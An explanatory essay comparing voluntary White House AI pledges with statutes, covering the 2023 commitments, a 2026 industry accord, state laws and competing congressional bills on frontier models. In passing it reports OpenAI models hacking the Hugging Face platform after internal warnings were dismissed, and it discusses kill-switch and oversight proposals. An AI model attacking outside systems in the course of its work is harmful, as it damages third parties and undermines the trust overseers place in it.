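# White House pledges and statute as ways to govern AI

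## What a White House pledge is and how it differs from a law

A White House pledge is a public promise that companies make at the White House's request and that the White House then announces. It creates no new legal duty. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. Since 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have asked AI companies for pledges on model safety, sexual imagery, schooling and electricity bills. Over the same years, several American states, the European Union and, on one narrow subject, the US Congress have passed statutes on some of the same matters. Companies such as Google and OpenAI now deal with both, and people disagree about which tool governments should rely on.

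### How a pledge comes about

No law specifies how to make a pledge, so the process varies. Usually officials and companies agree on a text, executives sign it or appear with the president at an event, and the White House publishes it. Congress does not vote, and no agency asks the public for comments.

The White House arranged the first AI pledge between May and July 2023. In May, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On July 21, those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the startup Inflection, announced their agreement, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The text of the pledge, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), contains eight commitments, including outside testing of new models and ways for users to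 recognize AI-made images and sound. The Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) immediately noted that some of the promises called for third-party oversight without naming who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

More companies joined later, and the text changed slightly. In July, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. By September, as Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), they covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. The White House issued the new wording without the amendment and vote that a legislature would have needed to change a law.

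Industry drafted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the safety pledge of September 2026. Ashley Gold of the news site Semafor broke the story in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026), and Stan (2026) used Gold's reporting and Politico's to reconstruct the events in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, got the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He took it to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on September 29. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text, and Huang gathered support among the guests. The process took about a week from dinner to signature. Signing was voluntary. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company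 signed. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no timeline.

Trump announced the energy pledge in his State of the Union address in February 2026, before executives of seven technology companies signed it at the White House on March 4 (The Washington Times, 2026). One speaker at the ceremony told Trump that the companies were making themselves "accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people" (White House, *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, 2026). The government also published a presidential document about the pledge in the Federal Register (2026), the official journal that carries agency rules and executive orders. Printing a promise there does not give anyone a right to sue over it, though a reader could easily take the document for a law because it says the companies "must pay for the full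 cost" of their power.

### Orders, contracts, regulations and statutes

Three of Trump's actions on September 29, 2026, illustrate the difference between a pledge, an executive order and a law. He signed the Accord with the companies. He also signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies have to follow the order, but newspapers and companies can still write "AI". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that he also called on Congress to write the new term into law. He had to ask Congress because the president cannot change the wording of existing statutes by himself.

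An **executive order** is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It mostly affects people outside government indirectly, through what agencies buy, fund and investigate. But where Congress has already given the president power over private firms, an order can use that power. Biden's AI order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. This is presumably why Wang and colleagues count the order as a mandatory measure, alongside the EU's AI Act. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

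A White House pledge resembles a contract in that it has a text and often signatures, but American courts look for an exchange before they enforce a promise, and the government typically promises nothing in return for a pledge. By contrast, if an agency buys an AI system and writes safety terms into the purchase, those terms bind the seller.

A **regulation** is a rule that an agency writes using power that a statute gives it. In the United States the agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments and then issues a final version, which companies can challenge in court. An agency with no statute behind it has no power to regulate. (The EU also calls its AI Act a "regulation". In EU law the word means an act that applies directly in every member country. The EU's legislature passed it, so here it counts as a statute.)

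Both Congress and the state legislatures pass statutes, and federal law can override state law, which is called **preemption**. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not legislate on a subject. Courts can also find a state law preempted because it conflicts with a federal one. A pledge does not preempt state law, so a company that signs the Accord must still follow California law.

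| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can change or end it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Signatories, as a matter of honor | Any signatory for itself; the White House and the companies together, by agreeing on a new text | Nobody directly, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead the public |
| Executive order | Federal agencies | The president, at any time; Congress, by statute; courts, if the order is unlawful | The president, through control of the agencies |
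| Contract | The parties | The parties, by agreement | Either party, in court |
| Regulation | Everyone in the group the rule covers | The agency, by making a new rule; Congress; courts | The agency, usually through fines or lawsuits |
| Statute | Everyone it covers | The legislature; courts, if it is unconstitutional | Agencies, prosecutors and attorneys general, and private plaintiffs where the statute allows |

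### The pledges and the laws, by date

The White House side of the record includes one executive order, because it sets up a voluntary scheme.

- **July 2023: the 2023 commitments.** Seven companies made the eight promises on safety, security and trust. Eight more, among them Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, followed on September 12, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, which made sixteen.
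- **September 12, 2024: image-based sexual abuse.** The White House (2024) announced promises by Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and the web archive Common Crawl to keep such images out of training data, with further promises from some of them.
- **June 2025: AI education.** More than 60 organizations promised money, materials and training for schools over four years, in support of an executive order on the same subject, the White House (2025) announced.
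- **March 4, 2026: the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.** Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised to pay the full cost of powering their data centers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) gives the list.
- **June 2, 2026: early government access.** Trump signed an order behind a voluntary framework that gives the government priority access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In September a coalition letter on the website of the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged him to make the framework public.
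- **September 29, 2026: the Accord.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of controls and audits for frontier models. Some outlets reported it under another name, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

These are the main binding measures from the same period.

- **The EU AI Act** came into force in August 2024, with duties that start in stages. It reaches American companies that offer their models in Europe.
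- **The TAKE IT DOWN Act**, a federal statute of May 2025, deals with intimate images that people post without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones.
- **State electricity laws.** Oregon and Texas, among other states, passed laws in 2025 on how very large power users such as data centers connect to the grid and what they pay.
- **California's SB 53**, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, a year to the day before the Accord, covers developers of frontier models.
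- **New York's RAISE Act**, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covers much the same ground.

Laws of this last kind must define which models count as frontier models, and they usually do so by how much computation the developer used in training.

### Why the United States has relied on pledges

The White House has used pledges partly because Congress has never passed a general AI statute. Without one, no federal agency has a mandate to write safety rules for AI developers, and a president who wants something from them soon can either ask for a pledge or use an older law. Biden did both within four months, using an older law for his executive order. His administration also said from the start that it wanted legislation, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said he would introduce some.

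Under Trump, the absence of federal AI legislation is partly a choice. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose while Congress remains at an impasse. Speaker Johnson told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House task force report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". On the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

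State legislatures have passed AI laws where Congress has not. Some members of Congress have tried to preempt these laws, so far without success. The best-known attempt, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, failed in July 2025 when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Some states therefore have binding rules on AI, while the federal government relies mostly on pledges.

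A president can also get a pledge within weeks, and needs no legal authority to ask for one. By contrast, the EU's AI Act took more than three years to come into force after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Voluntary commitments exist outside the United States too. Wang and colleagues list voluntary codes from Canada and the G7 group of rich democracies, and a set of company commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

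The two administrations gave their pledges different roles in their wider plans. Biden's officials presented the 2023 commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The Accord's signatories made a weaker statement about future law. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that they agreed it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and that they would carry them out regardless. The people involved also described the Accord differently. Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, each called it "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu interpreted as treating the job as done.

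### The questions that divide the two tools

Most of the argument between supporters of pledges and supporters of statutes comes down to five questions:

- Is the wording precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a company has complied?
- Do companies in fact do what they promised, or what the law requires?
- What happens to a company that does not?
- Does the measure survive a change of president?
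- Does a pledge make a later statute more likely, or less?

A company may keep a promise or obey a law by doing what it had already planned to do, so compliance alone does not show that the pledge or law had an effect. Measuring the effect requires a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the pledge or law. This is hard to estimate for AI after only three years. But governments ran pledge campaigns on wages, pollution and food long before this, and researchers have measured the results of several of them.

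## The case for pledges

On September 29, 2026, reporters asked Trump why the public should trust tech leaders to regulate themselves. "Because they're outstanding people," he replied, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that he also promised that day never to "stifle" a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Biden had been just as positive about his own pledge, calling the 2023 commitments "real" and "concrete", according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*.

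Neither president argued much for pledges in these remarks, but officials, executives and think tanks have given several reasons for them. They say that pledges are quick, draw on what companies know, and avoid the harm of bad laws. They also say that executives care about their reputations, and that a president can ask for things no federal law could easily require. These arguments are independent, so someone might agree that pledges are quick but doubt that executives worry much about breaking them.

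### Speed

AI companies release new models every few months or more often, and pledges can keep up with them better than laws can. So if a weak safeguard now is better than none, the president should ask for a pledge. Castro and Omaar, of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made this argument in response to the 2023 commitments. They wrote that "soft law" (norms without legal force) "can be created and refined much faster" than laws and regulations. In *Reflections from the 2025 Soft Law Summit*, Smith similarly describes soft law as a link between "fast-moving industries and slower-moving governments". Smith runs a center that promotes industry self-regulation, so has a professional stake in the idea.

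The day of the Accord illustrates the argument. While the executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected, so the bill did not pass that day. The White House had a signed text by the evening.

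But a quick signature helps only if it changes what the companies do. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the signatories were already taking some of the Accord's steps in some form, or had promised to before.

Critics can also reply that the people who point to the deadlock are helping to cause it. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Speaker Johnson told reporters only that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", without committing to a bill. This reply is weaker against Cruz. Roll Call reported that he was working with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic AI risks, and that he thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. In any case, the deadlock in Congress did not stop California and New York from legislating.

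David Robinson, who led safety work at OpenAI until he resigned in the autumn of 2026, agrees with supporters of pledges about the pace of AI development. The time between model generations "is measured in weeks", he said in ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). But he concluded that the Accord is "no substitute for hard law". If serious problems could arrive within a few model generations, a quick pledge looks more useful, but there is also less time to check whether companies are keeping it.

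### Knowledge and flexibility

According to Duball, Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for somebody to come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex. The fuller argument is that the people who build a model know the most about what it can do and how it fails. On this view, good safety rules depend on that knowledge and have to change as the models do, so companies should help write them in a form that everyone can easily revise. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, took this view on the day of the Accord, when he suggested convening the industry to find out what "self-imposed regs" companies thought they could operate within, perhaps with a certificate like those for quality management.

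The 2023 commitments show that revision can be useful. Under the July wording, none of the promises about particular models would have applied to a new model from a company that trailed the leaders, even if it was much stronger than the company's last one. The September rewording closed this gap two months later, which is very fast compared with legislation.

Mueller (2026) argues in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that ideal governance of AI is out of reach and that voluntary standards are the most promising "second-best". In Mueller's view, they do better than traditional regulation on four dimensions, including technical expertise. However, Mueller has in mind consensus standards developed through open processes with many kinds of participants. A few executives and officials settled the text of the Accord, so Mueller's argument supports the work of standards bodies more than it supports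 the Accord.

Expertise inside a company also helps the public only if managers act on it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before those models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Basu's summary of the report, executives dismissed the warnings.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company that knows its models well also knows which tests they would fail, and can choose other tests.

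Legislators also do not need to understand the models themselves. They can set up an agency, let it hire experts and give it the power to demand information, as Congress did for medicines and aircraft. Warner's bill followed this pattern, leaving the technical standards to the new board and requiring developers to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release. Delegation seems to answer the point about expertise well, but the point about flexibility less well, since agencies usually take longer than two months to change a rule.

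### The cost of early rules

In an opinion piece for the Washington Examiner, Juan Londoño, a technology policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, urged the administration to avoid "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before anyone fully understands its benefits. Londoño also argued that a government that answers every advance in AI with panic and heavier regulation does not have much of a policy.

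The case for starting with pledges is that lawmakers do not yet know which rules would help, and that mistakes in a statute are harder to undo than mistakes in a pledge. Members of the administration and its allies have made similar points. Vance compared the excitement about AI, and the attempts to regulate it, to the authorities' response to the COVID-19 pandemic, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported. Cruz said that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". Trump also points to competition with China, a race in which he says there is no "second place", so any delay from a bad rule would be especially harmful.

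Early rules may also favor large companies. Complying with a law takes lawyers, paperwork and audits, which a company with thousands of employees can pay for more easily than a startup can. Vance may have been thinking of this on September 14, when he said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse". The Korean newspaper Herald Economy (2026) took him to mean that established companies would gain from higher barriers to entry. That is the natural reading, but IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) points out that he did not explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain.

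Waiting makes sense as long as a mistaken law would do more damage than the accidents in the meantime. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts this will remain true. He told Rugaber and colleagues that the consequences of incidents like the recent hacks are "only going to get greater" as models improve.

Exempting small companies is a simpler way to address the worry about them. Few startups come near the computation thresholds in laws on frontier models. Besides, large companies can shape a pledge at least as easily as a law, as Meta and Nvidia did with the Accord.

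Supporters of pledges also complain about the cost of following different AI laws in different states. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at blocking such laws, and Cruz wants federal standards to address what he calls a "burgeoning patchwork". But a pledge cannot preempt state law, so anyone who mainly objects to the patchwork has a reason to want a federal statute.

Some of the enthusiasm for self-policing is commercial. ABC News reported that founders and funders at an investors' event in San Francisco in October 2026 said the government's hands-off approach would bring higher profits to companies building AI for defense and security. They may be right, but higher profits would not show whether the models will be safe.

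### Reputation

A chief executive who signs a promise beside the president does so on camera and under their own name. AI companies need the trust of customers, investors, employees and, increasingly, voters who live near data centers. If they would lose that trust by breaking a public promise, they have a reason to keep it even without the threat of a fine.

The signatories often talk about trust. At the White House, Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang told his audience that "safety is how trust is earned". Trump also appealed to honor, calling the Accord "morally binding" and comparing it to a constitution. BBB National Programs (2023), a nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for industry, wrote that the companies at Biden's earlier event were gathering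 for "more than just a photo op".

Reputation can work in this way only if outsiders can see when a company breaks its promise, and often they cannot. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer a year after the 2023 commitments that "we don't actually know the results of their red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Trump has said he would name someone to oversee the Accord, and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Such a committee could make a real difference to this problem if it published its findings.

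A reputation for safety also competes with other things executives want. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves when they could maximize the value of their shares. These goals may not always conflict, since a scandal can also hurt a share price. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which is some evidence that a company will make sacrifices for safety without a law. But OpenAI also acted without the Accord in place, so the example does not show that signing a pledge adds anything.

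### Reach

Congress can legislate only within its constitutional powers, and states and local governments control some of the matters that people care about most. A president can ask a company for anything, so a pledge can cover matters on which a federal law would be unconstitutional, legally doubtful or politically impossible to pass. Presidents have acted on this argument more often than they have stated it.

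Electricity is the clearest example of limited federal power, because state regulators mostly decide what households pay for it. Federal law bars the Department of Education from controlling what schools teach, but the White House still collected pledges of AI training and materials for schools in 2025. Federal power to make companies label AI-made images is also uncertain, because such a law could face a free-speech challenge.

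After the lunch in September 2026, Trump said that the executives had agreed to address local opposition to data centers, either by giving more money to local schools or by taking steps to reduce energy costs. Probably no federal agency could have ordered them to do this.

A pledge may influence governments abroad. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president for public policy at Amazon, said in 2024 that the 2023 commitments had served as a foundation for work with policymakers in Washington and "with governments globally".

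Pledges are most useful where nobody with legal authority is acting. But on electricity, states can require by law what a president can only request, and Oregon and Texas have already done so. The recipients of a pledge also need to be able to rely on it, and a school district cannot plan its budget around something the president told reporters.

### What supporters still want

Many people who welcome pledges do not think they are enough. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" that charts a path towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI, but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

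Londoño had been much harsher in August about a different voluntary scheme, the administration's unpublished framework for testing new models. He asked how the public would know that a model had no serious problems if nobody outside the evaluated companies knew what the tests covered and nobody published the results. He also asked whether a court could hold a company liable for the damage if it made a false safety claim but still got the government's approval. The Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) quotes these questions at length. His question about unpublished results also applies to the Accord, whose audit reports go to a committee of each company's own board.

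Several signatories have reservations too. Three months before it signed, OpenAI argued in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules. Amodei said at the White House that the mechanism for dealing with AI's risks was "still under discussion". Even Vance has said he would ideally like Congress and the White House to agree on any regulatory regime, so that they can "make it stick".

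The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) goes further and argues that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Londoño is also open to a federal framework, which *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) says could help both consumers and industry, but only if it is a single statute that preempts state law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written after the November elections, Londoño (2026) saw a chance to pass such a statute. Members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but any bill has to survive Trump's veto, and Londoño thinks this leaves room for a light-touch law that addresses the core concerns.

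## The case for statute

Many supporters of an AI safety statute want a stronger one than the light-touch law Londoño has in mind. Alex Pascal, the executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that the only way to reduce AI's harms to Americans is through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" among developers. Basu summed up the White House's terms on the day of the Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, objects to self-policing. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," she said in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

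Safety groups had made the same demand two weeks before the Accord, in a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Twenty organizations signed it, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They called the companies' recent transparency promises a step forward, but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." They asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further.

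### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

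**The FRONTIER Act**, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on government-licensed private evaluators called "independent verification organizations". Trahan introduced an earlier version in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not formally signed on to the revised bill. The July version would require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of that version, called it "a visibility bill at heart", though with an emergency power attached.

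The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would set up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This bill also leaves the testing to independent organizations.

**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Jacobs, the Democrat Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They consider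 SAFE the strongest of the three, but say its biggest problem is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

### Competition

Pascal's "race dynamics" are a standard problem in economics. Safety tests cost money and delay a release, so a company that runs them can lose customers to one that does not. Every company may then skip the tests, even if they would all be better off running them.

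An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Companies A and B have both promised to test each new model for several months before release. Together they can earn $1,000 million from a generation of models. They split this evenly if both test or both skip the tests, but if only one skips them, it gets to market first and takes $700 million. Testing costs a company $100 million. Each company that skips the tests also raises the risk of a serious accident, which would drive customers away from both. This added risk costs each company $100 million on average. The table gives A's profit, and B faces the same choice.

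| A's profit, in millions of dollars | If B keeps its promise | If B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | 400 | 100 |
| A breaks it, with no fine | 600 | 300 |
| A breaks it and pays a fine of 150 | 450 | 150 |
| A breaks it and pays a fine of 250 | 350 | 50 |

Without a fine, A earns $200 million more by breaking its promise, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both break their promises and earn $300 million each, instead of the $400 million each they would have earned by keeping them. If only A breaks its promise, A is a free rider because it pays for no tests itself but benefits from the public trust that B's tests help maintain.

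Suppose a statute requires the tests. If the fine for skipping them is $150 million, A still earns $50 million more by skipping them, so the companies pay the fine and the public is no safer. A fine of $250 million makes testing the better choice whatever B does. The fine must be larger if the regulator misses some violations. If it catches one in four, the fine must exceed $800 million.

A fine does not by itself solve the competition problem. The July version of the FRONTIER Act capped most penalties at $1 million per violation per day. In this example, even with the maximum penalty and certain detection, a single violation would have to last more than 200 days before A would do better to comply. The cap for defying an emergency order was $10 million a day, which would pass the same point after 20 days. Penalties could add up faster if a company committed several violations at once.

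A pledge could also solve the problem if customers would take more than $200 million of business away from a company that broke it. Fear of retaliation might work too, because companies release models repeatedly. If one breach would end the cooperation for good, A must choose between $400 million in every round and $600 million once followed by $300 million in each later round. Keeping the promise pays if A values each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before it. But this requires B to be able to see the breach and A to care about later rounds. An executive who thinks the next model will decide the race may not care about them. OpenAI expects AI that speeds up AI development to "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations", in a passage reproduced in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

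Pascal also said that the American people bear the costs of the race, which makes the case for a law stronger than the table does. If outsiders bore the whole cost of accidents, A and B would each earn $500 million if both skipped the tests, but only $400 million if both ran them. They would then have no commercial reason to keep a pledge, even if they trusted each other completely. Pascal presumably lists legal liability first because it makes companies pay for the harm they cause.

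### Companies that would not sign

The most careless companies may be the least willing to sign a pledge. In September 2026, Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that legislation was necessary "to make this a requirement of all companies" (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The Accord that followed two weeks later did not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

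The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a statute can set common rules for AI developers and add requirements for larger companies. It required any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. Only those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years had to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending also had to hire a licensed evaluator. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented these tiers as a way to spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape.

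For now, a statute may add only modest coverage, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed the Accord. It would add more if other companies learned to build dangerous models. But a statute with thresholds also leaves some companies out, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Trahan's summary of the July bill lists a power for the new regulator to raise the thresholds but none to lower them. American law also has trouble reaching a foreign developer that simply posts its model online, though a White House pledge does no better.

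### Public debate and legal rights

The third argument is that legislation gives more people a say. A few people settled the Accord, while the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act released a draft and revised it in response to criticism before introducing the bill. Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported the first draft, said that advice from researchers, experts and civil society had improved it. Beyer has also asked for comments on the SAFE AI Act. If either bill comes to a vote, members will have to take a public position, and voters can hold them accountable for it.

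A statute can also give rights to people who took no part in negotiating it. A person harmed by an AI system has no claim under the Accord but could have one under the SAFE AI Act's liability rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let state attorneys general sue for penalties and required companies to publish their audit reports with sensitive details removed. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed the Accord's auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

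The same article cites a September Reuters/Ipsos survey in which three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. That is a reason to doubt that the public would be content with whatever the companies offer, though it does not show which bill people would choose. An open process also does not guarantee a good rule, since lobbyists can comment on a draft as easily as anyone else and usually have more time to do it.

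### Bargaining with the president

A president who asks companies for a pledge also influences which chips they may export, which AI systems agencies buy and how regulators treat the companies. Companies may find the request hard to refuse, and outsiders cannot see what either side wanted in return. So even someone who likes a pledge's text might dislike giving one person this much freedom to bargain.

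Both left and right have complained about unwritten or secret rules. Londoño, a libertarian, objected to the administration's unpublished testing framework, as did the coalition that asked Trump to release it. In July 2026, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a bill requiring developers to be able to suspend their most powerful systems. In it, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, complained that the Commerce Department had been forced to "awkwardly" use an export law to shut down AI models. They worried mostly that the government lacked a proper tool, but companies also have little idea what the limits are when officials have to stretch an old law.

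The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set such limits. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, so the bill would have restrained the president as well as the companies.

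A statute would not necessarily stop officials from extracting favors from AI companies. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach by requiring approval before release. Officials could still use that power to extract favors unless the law clearly stated when they may refuse approval. No statute prevents a president from also asking for a pledge.

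### Signatories who ask for a law

Some companies that sign pledges also say they want legislation. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, the year it signed Biden's commitments. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement Pacing the Frontier. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a request for the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The request is not for any particular statute.

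Anthropic went furthest by drafting a bill. Two weeks after the company signed the Accord, Politico published details of the confidential draft, which Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," a spokesperson said, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also preempt some state AI laws.

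The competition argument gives a company an honest reason to ask for a law, because its rivals would have to bear the same costs. But a company can also ask for a law to get a weak one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The damage thresholds don't fully explain why the draft is weaker, since the July version of the FRONTIER Act used nearly the same ones. Hashim also worries that passing a weak bill now would keep a stronger one from passing later.

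### How a statute can fail

Influence of this kind, which political scientists call capture, can continue after a law passes. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire their own evaluators, who might go easy on a client to keep its business. To prevent this, the bill called for licenses and a yearly government report on the evaluators' independence. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by using government evaluators, but the government would have to find and pay enough experts. Even the lighter bill may need more staff than its sponsors planned for, a complaint made in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

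Statutes can also become obsolete. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that it licenses evaluators instead of writing technical tests into law. Fathom, an organization that backs independent verification, says that the evaluators could keep improving their methods and that the government could revoke the license of any whose work proved unreliable. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar argument.

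This flexibility makes the standard vague. In the July version, evaluators had to judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent evaluators could disagree completely about that, and a company could choose the more lenient one. A statute that listed exact tests would be easier to enforce, but the tests might be out of date before the first audit.

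The most serious reply is that Congress may never pass any of these bills, in which case even a weak pledge is better than nothing. As of mid-September, none of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor. The Senate had no timetable for voting on its own AI bills either, which ranged from John Kennedy's shutdown requirement to Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should make a floor vote more likely, though Trump could still veto any bill that passes.

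## The case for a pledge first and a law later

A president can also get a pledge now, see which parts work, and then ask Congress to write those parts into law. According to the text of the Accord quoted by Roll Call, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". American presidents have moved from voluntary to compulsory measures before, as Lyndon Johnson did in the 1960s with limits on companies' foreign investment.

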